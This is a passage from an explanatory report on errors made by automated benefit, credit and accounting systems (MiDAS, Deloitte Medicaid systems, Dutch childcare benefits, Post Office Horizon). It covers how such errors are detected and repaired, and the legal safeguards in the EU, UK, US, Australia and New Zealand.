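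The two remaining officials avoided liability in 2023 through qualified immunity, which protects US officials unless they violate clearly established law. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit had let the case proceed on the allegation that MiDAS cut off benefits without a hearing. Evidence later showed that the four remaining claimants had received notices months or years before they lost any money. The court found no earlier case that clearly made such notices inadequate, so it ruled for the officials without deciding whether the notices were constitutional. The claims against the two contractors were still pending.

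The damages came from another lawsuit, against the agency itself. A state court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Few of the people MiDAS had accused received any of the money. The agency first estimated that the system affected more than 40,000 people, but a 2019 ruling excluded anyone who first lost money before 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. The settlement averages about $6,200 per claimant before legal fees. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that all of them would receive more than they had lost.

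### When a contractor runs the system

Bridge Michigan reports that Michigan chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. Deloitte was already operating the state's Medicaid eligibility system, and at least 25 states have hired it to build or run similar systems.

In September 2025 Michigan refused Medicaid to Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory disease. She qualified through a programme for disabled people who work, which should have counted only half her earnings. The state already had information about her disability, but her lawyer believes its system failed to register it and so applied the wrong income formula. Noon paid for her medicines herself and saw her doctor less often until the state approved her in January. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, published in July 2026, found that the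 system had refused other disabled people or put them in programmes with much less cover.

Deloitte replied that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people. It said the states own these systems and specify how they work. Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem. But Deloitte changed the system in January 2025, at the state's request, so that it no longer enrols people in a family planning programme before checking them for fuller cover. Michigan maintains that the change was not to correct an error.

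The Michigan reporting relies on individual cases, emails and lawyers' accounts, so it doesn't establish how often the system fails. Noon's lawyer hears of perhaps two or three similar refusals a month. The evidence from Tennessee and Texas is stronger. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the Constitution in running its Deloitte-built system, and wrote that the state's Medicaid agency knew the system was flawed. Deloitte was not a defendant. In Texas, system errors removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid, according to a federal audit quoted by KFF Health News.

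Who pays for a correction depends on what the parties call it. Deloitte says it repairs a "defect" without charge, while a "change request" is new work that the state pays for. KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* gives two examples of how unclear this distinction can be. In Florida, a state employee testified that the system had gone back to giving new mothers two months of cover instead of twelve. A Deloitte manager testified that this was not a defect but that the company had fixed it for free. He thought a different defect might have caused some mothers to lose their cover. In Kentucky, a fault that kept a woman's new application from going through online took ten months to fix. The state called it a "limitation of the system" and paid $522,455.

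A contractor that bills for changes has less reason to get everything right the first time. The Deloitte manager in effect conceded this when he agreed that extra hours mean extra revenue. States also bear only part of the cost of a bad contract, because the federal government pays 90% of the cost of building these systems and 75% of the cost of running them. A state could define a defect as any result that contradicts the eligibility rules in force when the contractor delivered the software. Bidders would probably charge more under that definition, but the state would know the price before anyone lost cover.

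Deloitte fairly points out that states make the policy choices and that millions of people get benefits through these systems every day. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that state officials and Deloitte translate policy into code together in private, so outsiders often need a lawsuit to find out which of them made a mistake.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

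From 2013, a model that learned from past cases scored applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and that staff could not see why an application had scored highly. But officials also did a lot of damage without the model. A special team investigated whole childcare agencies and assumed that 80% of their clients were guilty. In 2014 it classed 317 clients of one Eindhoven agency as fraudsters, nearly all of them dual nationals, although inspectors had found no evidence of fraud there.

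The rule on repayment turned small faults into large debts. If a family received €10,000 in benefit but failed to pay €500 of its own share of the childcare bill, the tax authority demanded all €10,000 back. A missing signature could have the same result. Officials also labelled some parents grossly negligent, which barred them from the usual repayment plans.

Each branch of the state had a chance to stop this:

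- Parliament passed a benefits law in 2005 without a hardship clause, and demanded tougher enforcement after a gang's benefit fraud became public in 2013.
- The tax authority did not change its policy when one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned in 2017 that it was acting unlawfully.
- The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld full repayment for years. In October 2019 it decided that the law had let officials consider proportionality after all.

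Officials could therefore say that the law tied their hands, and until 2019 the court agreed with them.

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The ministers accepted responsibility collectively, but their resignation did not establish who had done what. An election was already due two months later, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after it.

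Repair has taken longer than promised. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, and more to those who had lost more. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised over 40,000 of them as victims. Palmen, whose warning had been ignored, became the junior minister in charge of the repair in late 2024. The government was then aiming to settle the remaining claims by the end of 2027, so in 2026 some parents were still waiting for the rest of their compensation.

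### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The victims of the British Post Office scandal were subpostmasters rather than service users. These self-employed people ran post office branches and had to make up any money missing from their accounts. Fujitsu's accounting software, Horizon, reported shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters based on its data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

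The Horizon scandal matters here because subpostmasters had to show that the computer was wrong. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the government's law reform advisers had called it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. Such evidence was hard for subpostmasters to get because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. The Post Office sued one subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, for £25,859. He asked for details of the thousands of calls that other branches made each month about technical problems, but the Post Office refused, saying this would be onerous. He lost the case and went bankrupt with £321,000 in legal costs.

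The presumption can mislead a court even when a computer is nearly always right. Suppose software wrongly reports a shortfall in one of every 1,000 monthly accounts, and somebody steals in one of every 2,000. Across 11,000 branches, that makes 132 false shortfalls and 66 thefts a year. Two-thirds of the shortfalls would be software errors, even though the software is 99.9% reliable.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption. But changing the rule for criminal trials would not help most benefit claimants, because an agency's decision usually stands until the claimant disproves it, as people who received Robodebt notices found.

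### Finding a systemic error early

The simplest way to detect a systemic error is to count refusals and removals every week and investigate sudden changes. Small groups need separate counts. Suppose a programme has a million members, 5,000 of them disabled people who work, and a fault removes half of that group. Total enrolment falls by only 0.25%, which is easy to miss.

Michigan's Medicaid enrolment among people with disabilities fell by 10% over about four years. The then head of a mental health association thought this unusual, while the state attributed it to several causes, including renewals after the pandemic and people moving to other kinds of cover. Nobody can tell the cause from the drop alone, so somebody has to check a sample of the people who left.

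US states already take such samples in unemployment insurance. Each year they reinvestigate at least 150 randomly chosen denials of each of three types, and contact the claimants and employers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*. These samples provide good evidence about common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault causes 1% of denials, a sample of 150 has a 22% chance of including no denials caused by that fault (0.99^150). A sample of denials could also miss errors made by a system like MiDAS if it leaves out fraud findings about benefits already paid.

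A staged rollout starts with a few cases, and a stopping rule sets in advance what result will halt it. If MiDAS was as inaccurate in its first month as it later proved, a hand review of 20 random fraud findings would almost certainly have shown Michigan's staff that most were wrong. Michigan had no stopping rule, and neither did HMRC's first child benefit rollout. The evidence for staged rollouts comes mostly from launches like these that went wrong without one, but reviewing 20 cases takes little work.

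Independent audits have a mixed record. Michigan's Auditor General reported on MiDAS in June 2015, and the agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that August. Its director credited warnings from staff, so the audit may not have caused the change. In 2010 the same audit office had warned that Michigan could not maintain its Medicaid system without the contractor, Deloitte. Deloitte was still running the system 16 years later, although the state says it could now manage alone.

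### Repairing every case

The first repair is to stop the harm, before deciding what each person deserves. In 2017 Michigan halted all collection from people with a fraud finding from the MiDAS period while staff were still reviewing the cases (Hector, 2017).

Fixing a system's code does not correct the decisions it has already produced. In April 2022 Georgia found a defect in its Deloitte-run system that miscalculated how much to take back from families the state had overpaid. In some cases the state took a family's entire food or cash benefit. The defect may have affected more than 25,000 cases. Deloitte installed a fix in February 2024, but the state needed a separate change order to correct all existing cases.

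Reopening every similar case, without waiting for appeals, is the remedy with the strongest evidence. Michigan's review reversed nearly nine times as many fraud findings as people had appealed. British courts quashed about 100 subpostmasters' convictions in just over three years, and a 2024 Act of Parliament then cleared hundreds more at once. Ministers accepted that the Act might also clear a few guilty people. An agency that reopens benefit cases in bulk takes a similar risk, but the stakes are much lower because it can check eligibility again later.

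Automatic reinstatement also works well when the agency's records identify the people affected. About half a million people regained Medicaid this way after the household software fault. When people have to apply for a remedy, many don't. Only 39% of those eligible for the MiDAS settlement filed a claim, even though the lawyers and the claims administrator spent more than a year trying to reach them.

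There is much less evidence that compensation prevents further errors, especially when taxpayers fund it and the officials and contractors involved pay nothing. It is still owed to people who lost a home or took on debt, because a refund doesn't cover those losses. A flat sum like the Dutch €30,000 is quicker to pay than an individual award, but a parent who lost €3,000 gets the same amount as one who lost a house, unless the second makes a longer claim. Michigan varied its payments by each person's losses and hardship. The first were due in early 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide who had committed fraud.

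## Legal safeguards and their limits

Compensation comes long after people lose a service. Other legal safeguards are meant to work sooner, by requiring an organisation to warn people, explain its decision, correct its records, involve a human, hold a hearing or test its software before using it. Each of these duties applies only under certain conditions, and it doesn't protect someone whose case narrowly fails to meet them.

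Several of the main laws changed in 2026. This is where they stood in early December.

| Law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Restricts decisions that software makes alone | In force, with amendments proposed |
| AI Act (EU) | Sets duties for high-risk AI, including in benefits and credit | In force, but those duties start on 2 December 2027 |
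| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Loosens the UK's version of Article 22 | New rules in force since 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Would have made companies prevent discrimination by AI | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Requires notice, record-keeping and human review | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 (New Zealand) | Lets software make many more benefit decisions | In force since 1 July 2026 |

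### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing a loan is significant enough to qualify.

The article works as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Under the third exception, the authorising law must set the safeguards. Benefits agencies mostly rely on such laws, so a claimant's protection depends on what the national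 parliament wrote. German social law, for example, allows fully automated decisions but requires the authority to consider important facts from the claimant that the software would have missed.

An organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a clerk who approves everything. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had shut drivers out of their accounts after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that the review was more than symbolic.

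Article 22 does not cover decisions in which a caseworker reads the file properly and then follows the score. Other cases are harder to classify, such as HMRC's child benefit suspensions, which staff made with little information beyond the data match.

### When a score is itself a decision

A lender in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and erase some allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

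The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score led to a refusal almost every time.

The judges were worried that the applicant might not get an explanation from either company. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

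The ruling does not define "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score would presumably meet the test, but one that refuses 60 might not. So the same score could count as a decision when SCHUFA sells it to the first lender but not when it sells it to the second. The reasoning might also cover a fraud score that nearly always leads an agency to suspend a payment, although the case was about contracts.

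### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which they are allowed. It also proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make it.

The disagreement is mostly about the word "necessary". On a strict reading, automation would hardly ever be necessary, because a bank could always hire people to assess loans. On a loose reading, nearly any lender could use the exception, and the ban would have little effect. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the clarification the Commission's most useful on this article. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in credit, employment and access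 to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents EU governments, partly reverses the proposed change by restoring the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions. Barczentewicz reports that the point about contracts remains only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide courts but does not bind them like an article. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has adopted its own, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

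### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive approach built on safeguards. A lender no longer needs a contract, a law or consent before its software can refuse an applicant, and can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", one of the ordinary grounds for using personal data. It must still tell the applicant about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask.

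The law firm Slaughter and May points out that stricter rules remain for sensitive information such as health and ethnicity. Software that decides a disability claim from medical records therefore faces tighter limits than software that refuses a loan because of the applicant's income. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as such involvement.

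The change may not matter much for state benefits, because a 1998 law already let computers make social security decisions. Private lenders and landlords gain more freedom to automate decisions.

The government wanted a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, welcomed the clearer rules and their safeguards, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*. Supporters can also argue that customers benefit from instant decisions, most of which are approvals in many markets. But it is unclear how much the old law restricted automated decisions. According to a commentary from Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, businesses often lobbied for them without realising that they were already legal and needed human oversight only in some circumstances.

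The main argument against the change is that it moves work from the organisation to the person. A lender used to need a specific justification before automating refusals. Now the applicant has to suspect a mistake and ask for a human review, and many people with a good case may never ask, as happened with Michigan's fraud findings.

### American triggers

Colorado's new law has a broader trigger than Article 22. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). If software had strongly shaped a decision, the law would still apply even if a person signed it. The company xAI is challenging the law in court, which could delay its start.

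Since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may deny care in California as not medically necessary, and a health plan may not leave that decision to AI. This rule is easier to check than Article 22 of the GDPR because it specifies who must decide, but it cannot ensure that the reviewer spends more than a second or two on each case.

### The explanation a company owes

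A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the courts call CK, asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result. The information CK received suggested that, despite the refusal, their credit was good. Dun & Bradstreet declined to say more, citing trade secrets.

Under the GDPR, people subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a company must explain, briefly and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company might meet the requirement by telling the person how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must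 show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

The court in CK came close to approving counterfactual explanations, even though they work poorly when records are wrong. Requests for an explanation like the one in CK therefore work better when people also use their GDPR right to get a copy of their data.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. Their argument is convincing for wrong records, because a copy of the data can reveal them. It is less convincing for disagreement between equally good models, because the explanation covers the procedure the lender used, not the 19 other models it might have trained.

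Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR's Article 22 misses. It formally began to apply in August 2026, but the provisions that classify benefits and credit systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an organisation has a plausible reason to refuse a request.

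US lenders have a more specific duty to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision or tell them how to get those reasons. Lenders can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. This duty covers credit, so a landlord who rejects a tenant does not have the same duty to give reasons.

### Notice, and the chance to correct a record

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord or lender that turns someone down because of a credit or screening report must name the company that supplied it. The person has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any entry. The company generally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. It must also notify whoever supplied the entry, who must investigate too.

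These rights cover wrong facts but not poor scoring. They could not have helped Mary Louis, whose score ignored her housing voucher. They can also be too slow for housing, since a landlord is unlikely to keep a flat empty for 30 days.

The GDPR covers a wider range of records. People can have wrong data corrected, and the organisation must tell everyone it gave the data to, so that they can correct their copies, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. While the organisation checks a disputed record, the person can ask it to stop using that record for most purposes. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, or three if the case is complex. The UK has the same time limits, but the two people who took the Home Office to court over their eVisas had waited far longer.

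The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 may be the best protection against false matches. If a federal agency finds a discrepancy by matching databases, it generally cannot stop someone's benefit on that basis alone. It must first verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to respond, usually 30 days. Under a rule like this, HMRC would have had to keep paying Tina Pearson at least until it had evidence other than the flight data. But the Act covers only certain matches involving federal records or federal agencies, so it may not apply when a state compares its own databases or buys data from a company.

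Some laws only require organisations to tell people that software is involved in decisions. Under the AI Act, organisations will have to inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and larger companies must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or help to make. These descriptions are useful to journalists and campaigners, but someone whose payment has stopped needs a letter about their own case.

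### A hearing before the payment stops

In the 1960s, New York City could end a family's welfare after allowing only a written objection, and hold a hearing later. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the hearing had to come first. Because welfare recipients had nothing else to live on, an eligible person could become destitute while waiting to prove the mistake. The court required notice of the reasons, a chance to speak in person and question opposing witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who relies on the evidence from the hearing.

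Six years later the court declined to extend this to disability insurance. The Social Security Administration had ended George Eldridge's benefits after reading his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court held that a hearing after the cut-off was enough. It gave judges three things to weigh:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help.
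3. What the safeguard would cost the government, in money and administrative work.

The majority thought that Eldridge's loss was less severe because people do not have to be poor to receive disability insurance, and that doctors' reports were fairly reliable. More hearings would also have been expensive.

The test has a different result for Walter Barry, who lost his food aid in Michigan. The state's computers checked recipients against a police list of outstanding warrants and disqualified anyone who matched. The warrant in Barry's name was for someone who had stolen his identity. His notice mentioned only a "criminal justice disqualification".

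| Factor | Barry's case |
|---|---|
| His loss | Money for food, which he could not easily replace |
| Risk of a mistake | High, because a match did not show that he was the suspect or, as federal law required, that he was fleeing |
| Value of another safeguard | High, because details of the warrant would have helped him show the mix-up |
| Cost to the state | Low for a better letter and a call to the police, higher for a full hearing |

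The case for a useful notice is very strong on these facts. The case for a hearing before food aid is cut off is also strong, because the aid depends on need, as welfare did in *Goldberg*. A federal appeals court ruled against Michigan in 2016, finding that its notices were inadequate and that it had disqualified people whom the law did not exclude.

The third factor causes problems when the fault is in the software. Suppose it would cost $50,000 to examine the matching program. As Citron predicted, that looks excessive when compared with one man's $200 a month, but if the program had wrongly cut off 5,000 people, the examination would cost $10 per person. Courts can consider the cost per person when people sue together, as the plaintiffs did in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

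Some losses fall outside this protection. The Constitution limits governments, so it does not require a tenant screening company to give anyone a hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) that people do not get individual hearings about a general benefit cut made by Congress, even if the notice does not tell them their new amount. An agency might describe a coding mistake as a general change of this kind, but Congress has not authorized software that misapplies the law.

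An Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt, but the tax office later said the letter was a mistake. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the majority of a federal court held that no decision had been made because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Statutes can avoid this problem by treating a computer's result as the agency's decision, as Australia's social security law does. Where no such statute applies, a person may have to establish that there was a decision before they can appeal against it.

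### Testing before anyone gets hurt

Every protection described so far starts with one person's case. The AI Act would also make organisations look for faults beforehand. Its high-risk category includes AI that public bodies use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and AI that scores people's credit. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign competent staff to oversee them and monitor how they perform. Before first use, public bodies and organisations that use credit-scoring systems will also have to assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights.

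The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A private lender's older system can remain exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an old model, so a lender could install a scoring system in 2029 and have none of these duties if the vendor had first sold that model in 2026. This gives vendors a reason not to change old designs, even those that need improvement.

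The United States relies more on instructions to agencies. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human review and appeals where appropriate. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memo does not bind the state agencies that run Medicaid, food aid and unemployment insurance.

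Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement law drops both requirements and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law does stop companies from using contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination to others, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That could discourage the kind of blame-passing seen in Michigan.

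Australia's Robodebt royal commission proposed a single legal framework for automated government decisions. It would require agencies to explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Another body would monitor and audit the systems. The government consulted on the framework in late 2024, but the aged care algorithm came into use a year later without the openness the commission had recommended.

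### New Zealand's standard

New Zealand has one of the most complete sets of written safeguards for automated benefit decisions. These safeguards now matter much more because the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 lets software make almost any benefit decision, while the law previously allowed only a few. Parliament passed the Act in a single day in May, without public submissions.

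The Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* requires the ministry to assess accuracy, reliability and bias before it automates a decision, and to check that the system will not deny people their correct entitlement. The ministry must tell affected people the outcome, who is accountable and how to challenge the decision. Challenges must go to a human reviewer who has the power to correct the decision and can look beyond the facts the software used. The standard covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a program like Robodebt's.

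The ministry says it automates tasks such as renewing unemployment benefit when a person meets all the criteria. Work and Income's *Automated decision-making* adds that it does not use generative AI for these decisions. If software only renews payments and sends doubtful cases to staff, it could prevent procedural terminations at little risk. However, the standard does not limit automation to approvals.

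CCS Disability Action, which supports disabled people, argues against the new law in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026). It points out that the standard is an internal document that the ministry can rewrite without Parliament. The ministry's chief executive can also approve exceptions. The Law Society wants to keep opaque systems out of benefit decisions, and the Human Rights Commission warned that the rushed process left no chance to test the safeguards. The Law Commission is now reviewing automated decisions across government.

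CCS Disability Action also argues that a system built to save money will be biased towards refusal. The government expects to pay out about NZ$55 million less in benefits over four years, but some of the savings could come from correcting overpayments, so the figure does not prove bias. Checking a random sample of automated refusals and reductions would help to show whether the system is biased.

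### Cases the safeguards still miss

An organisation can easily avoid a rule about solely automated decisions by having a person approve each one. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each case can approve 1,000 refusals in under three hours. Regulators can treat this as meaningless human involvement, but the person refused sees only a letter with a human signature. It would help if organisations had to record how long reviewers spend on cases and how often they change the result, and disclose this when someone challenges a decision.

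Laws about AI also miss much of the software that has done the most harm. The EU's definition and the White House memo both leave out systems that only carry out rules written by people, so neither would probably cover Robodebt's averaging. It is not entirely clear which systems the EU's definition excludes, because the EU's 2026 amendments list "expert and knowledge-based systems" as a type of AI, and some benefits software resembles these. Article 22 and New Zealand's standard avoid this problem because they cover automation of any kind.

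The law often requires less of private providers than of the state, even when their service is just as necessary. A welfare recipient in New York gets a hearing before payments stop, but a customer whose bank closes their account because of a false match generally does not. India's Supreme Court narrowed this difference in its digital access ruling by directing regulators to change the checks at private banks and phone companies.

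Even a clear right is of limited use if nobody enforces it. EU countries can decide whether to fine their own public bodies under the GDPR, and complaining to a regulator does not normally restore a service while the complaint is pending. CK won a ruling in Austria in a case about a €10 phone contract, but the dispute over enforcing it went to the Court of Justice, which took almost three years to answer the questions referred to it.

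Most of these laws also let people lose a service before their challenge is decided. In *Mathews*, the majority accepted that Eldridge could wait more than a year for a final decision, partly because he would receive full back payment if he won. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge's family had already lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession.
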